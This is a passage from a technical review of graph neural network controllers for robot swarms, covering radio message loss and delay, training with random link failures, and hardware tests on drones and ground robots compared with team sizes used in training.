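Most of the extra time already appears in the second row, where no messages travel between robots. It comes from limits on how real robots move, which the simulation left out. Most of the failures appear only once messages travel by radio. Running the copies out of step lowered the success rate by about four points, which could be due to chance with 192 runs. In another simulation, with message delays, the success rate again fell sharply while the time changed much less. Blumenkamp and colleagues conclude that delays make the robots slower to react, so they collide.

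### Lost, late and out of step

The same researchers measured the radio links separately, using five small computers placed 2 to 10 metres apart. With default settings and 200 messages per second, only 44% of the messages arrived. With the best settings, about 84% arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost. If losses are independent, a robot that listens to four others receives all four messages in only about half of the rounds. All 20 messages in a team of five arrive in about 3% of rounds, so the robots' communication graph almost never matches the one the simulation would have used.

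In the earlier row of three nodes, with data (1, 2, 4) and weights (1, 0.5), node 2's output drops from 4.5 to 2.5 if it misses the message from node 3. Node 3 still receives node 2's message and outputs 5 as before. The edge now runs one way, so S is no longer symmetric, and the deterministic stability bounds rely on a symmetric S.

Late messages make a node combine data from different moments. Suppose the data changes to (2, 3, 5), but node 2 still holds the old value from node 1. Node 2 then outputs 3 + 0.5·(1 + 5) = 6, but the correct output is 4.5 for the old data and 6.5 for the new. Permutation equivariance still holds, because renumbering the robots together with their links and delays only reorders the outputs, but it doesn't make the outputs more accurate.

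A robot's neighbours can also differ from those in training. In training, the robots can't all communicate with each other while they file through the gap. When Blumenkamp and colleagues let every robot receive messages from all the others, the success rate was 66.7% instead of 70.3%. When they varied the communication range at random around 2 metres, it was 62.5%. The success rate fell in both tests, as expected, but neither drop is large enough to rule out chance.

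A robot that misses a message can wait for it or carry on without it. Waiting keeps the neighbourhood complete, but the slowest link then delays the robot. *NeuroMesh* (Zhou, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) presents software for running graph neural networks on robots that supports both options. Each message carries a time and a sequence number, so that a robot can keep only the newest message from each neighbour and delete any that are too old.

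Message size strongly affects delay and loss. On three moving robots, the best of their radio set-ups delivered 128-byte control messages in 4.8 milliseconds and lost 0.3% of them. Camera data of 3.15 megabytes took 2.7 seconds, with 10.9% lost. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 2.7 metres before its neighbours received the data.

Crowding should make delays longer, because nearby robots share the same radio channel. *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (2024) simulates this with random delays whose average is proportional to the number of neighbours in range. If that is realistic, each robot in a team denser than the training team has more neighbours and receives older messages.

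### Training with random link loss

One remedy is to drop messages during training as well. In *Stochastic Graph Neural Networks*, Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2020) keep each edge independently with probability p and draw a new random graph for every multiplication by S. The term S²x becomes S₂S₁x, where S₁ and S₂ are two random versions of S. Because the graphs are redrawn at each training step, training favours weights that perform well on average over many patterns of lost messages, and no robot can rely on always hearing a particular neighbour.

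Their theorem limits how much the output varies from one pattern of losses to another. For a single filter, the variance of the output, summed over the nodes, is at most

p(1 − p) · 2αMKC² · ‖x‖²,

plus terms of order p²(1 − p)². M is the number of edges, K is the number of steps the filter reaches, and α is 1 for the adjacency matrix and 2 for the Laplacian. C limits the slope of a generalised frequency response, which has a separate eigenvalue for each multiplication because each uses a different graph. For a whole network the bound also grows with width and depth. With two layers of 32 features, filters that never amplify and ReLU, it is 64 times larger.

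In the row of three with p = 0.9, the variance is 0.56 and the main term of the bound is 1.89. The bound gets looser as the team grows because it contains a factor of M, the number of robots. For the same filter on 100 robots with six neighbours each, the variance is at most 0.135‖x‖², but the bound is 13.5‖x‖². Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight and value it for identifying which design choices matter.

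The bound covers only the spread around the average output. It is zero when p = 0, where every message is lost and each robot consistently ignores the others. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) covers a network trained on the intact graph and then run with random link losses. There, the expected change in the output is at most a constant times the probability of losing a link. In the row of three, a 10% chance of losing each link moves the average output from (2, 4.5, 5) to (1.9, 4.25, 4.9), and a 20% chance moves it twice as far. Both results assume independent losses on a fixed underlying graph, so they don't cover delays or the feedback from the robots' own movements.

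In simulated flocking with 50 agents, a network trained with random link failures performed better and more consistently than an ordinarily trained one when links failed at random, and its advantage grew as more links failed. In another test, a node had to identify which community of a 40-node graph a signal came from. When 20% to 70% of links failed, the ordinary network did about as well as random guessing, while the one trained with link failures still performed well.

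These tests use the same kind of loss as the training. Gao and colleagues remove an edge in both directions at once, but a radio can lose a message in only one direction, and real losses may come in bursts. The narrow passage would be a good hardware test of the method, since Blumenkamp and colleagues trained with perfect links but measured a delivery rate of about 84%.

Another remedy is to make each robot less dependent on the latest message. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot plans a short sequence of actions and keeps following it when no messages arrive. Four robots still reliably reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of the run.

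### Later tests on drones and ground robots

In *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026) also use the network for a less time-critical task. Once a second, it proposes an intermediate goal for each drone, and a conventional controller on the drone flies it there while keeping a safe distance from the others. They trained the network on ten simulated robots and flew four quadrotors, which formed a series of shapes in a room with motion-capture cameras. Any drone could take any position in the shape.

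Each drone exchanges two rounds of messages with its nearest neighbours and waits until all the messages have arrived. A round took about 26 milliseconds on average, and the whole calculation took between 51 and 134 milliseconds, depending on the drone. In simulation, delays of up to 200 milliseconds lengthened the task by about 4% to 6%, but a delay of 600 milliseconds lengthened it by 32% to 39%. The real flights took about as long as the simulated ones.

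The contrast with the narrow passage probably comes more from the task and the separate controller than from better radio links. The drones flew at no more than about 0.5 m/s, so they moved at most 7 centimetres during the longest calculation. The wheeled robots could move at up to 1.5 m/s, and a late message could directly cause a collision. It is also unclear whether the drones used the original trained weights, because they sensed four goals and two other robots, compared with five goals and three robots in training. The researchers must have either filled the gaps in the input or trained another version.

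Zhou and colleagues adapted the passage policy to three ground robots that can't move sideways, each with its own goal. The success rate was 80% in simulation and 60% on the physical robots, even with corrections to wrong turning speeds during the runs. They attribute the gap mainly to turning control, so better radio links alone wouldn't close it. They also ran a goal-assignment network outdoors on five robots and report that the robots reached 93.92% of the goals with 128-byte messages. But they describe 20 runs with five goals each, or 100 goals in total, which should give a whole-number percentage, so the outdoor success rate is unclear.

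Some hardware tests involve no messages between robots. Zhang and colleagues flew GCBF+, their collision-avoidance network, on up to eight small drones after training it on eight simulated agents. A single laptop computed all the drones' actions 50 times a second and sent them by radio. In 32 trials, six drones swapped places across a circle without a collision. These trials are good evidence that the policy copes with real flight, though a true collision rate of up to about 9% could still produce 32 clean trials. The drones also avoided an obstacle that a person moved around at random, and landed on four moving ground robots.

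*Learning Resilient Formation Control of Drones with Graph Attention Network* (2024) also runs its network on a central computer. Five drones held a formation that had not appeared in training, so the experiment tested a new formation on physical robots, but not a larger team.

A trained policy may also have to work with a smaller team. Wang and colleagues ran LEGO, the controller with a coordinate frame for each robot, on two drones chasing a third. They switched off one pursuer partway through, and the other continued the chase. The policy therefore kept running with one fewer robot, but the demonstration includes no success rate.

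### Twenty quadrotors outdoors

Agarwal, Vatnsdal and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, described in *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops* (2023, current version 2026). They flew up to 20 quadrotors over a field with a hidden map of important places. Each drone saw only a 4 × 4 metre patch, and the team had to spread out so that every important place was close to some drone. The flights, satellite navigation and messages were real, but software simulated what the drones saw.

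The messages passed through two Wi-Fi routers, and each drone used only those from drones within 16 metres. Without waiting for the others, each drone processed what it saw five times a second, combined the latest messages 2.5 times a second and updated its velocity ten times a second. Information could therefore take up to 0.4 seconds to cross one hop, 40 times as long as in the flocking simulations. At their top speed of 1.25 m/s, the drones moved half a metre in that time, which matters little when the goal is to spread out over a field.

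Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller gap between simulation and reality with 20 drones than with ten, and attribute this to the larger team's ability to share information. However, the ten drones flew over a 32-metre square and the 20 over a 64-metre square, so each drone in the larger team had twice as much ground. Satellite positioning was typically off by 1 to 2 metres, an error that matters less when drones are farther apart. Three real flights of ten drones from the same starting positions also varied a lot, with final costs of 0.29, 0.33 and 0.51.

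They describe these team sizes as different from those in training. *LPAC* (2024), which introduced the policy, uses 32 robots and 32 important places as its standard problem, so the policy probably trained on 32 robots, a larger team than the 20 drones.

### More robots than in training

The table lists the hardware tests for which the training size is known or can be inferred.

| Test | Robots in training | Robots on hardware | How messages travelled |
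|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage, Blumenkamp and colleagues | 5 | 5 | Directly or through a router |
| Swapping places, Zhang and colleagues | 8 | Up to 8 | None between drones |
| Forming shapes, Goarin and colleagues | 10 | 4 | Between onboard computers |
| Goal assignment, Zhou and colleagues | 5 (one input per goal) | 5 | Mesh radio |
| Covering a field, Agarwal and colleagues | Probably 32 | Up to 20 | Through two routers |

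None of these tests used more physical robots than the policy had trained with. The others also used only three to five robots. *The Cambridge RoboMaster* (2024), which describes a later version of the platform from the passage test, lists several more graph-network policies, each run on at most five robots.

All the evidence in these studies for teams larger than those in training therefore comes from simulations, including those with the 1,024 agents of GCBF+, the 50 robots of Goarin and colleagues and the 100 drones of the coverage study. The radio evidence for large teams is emulated. Zhou and colleagues used wired computers with an artificial bandwidth limit to imitate 50 robots, and the message rate on each link fell from 200 to 95 per second.

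Experiments on physical robots show that these policies can work with real motion, position errors and, in slower tasks, real radio links. Testing transfer to a larger team might not require more hardware, because Agarwal and colleagues already have 20 quadrotors and could train the coverage policy on ten robots, then fly all 20.
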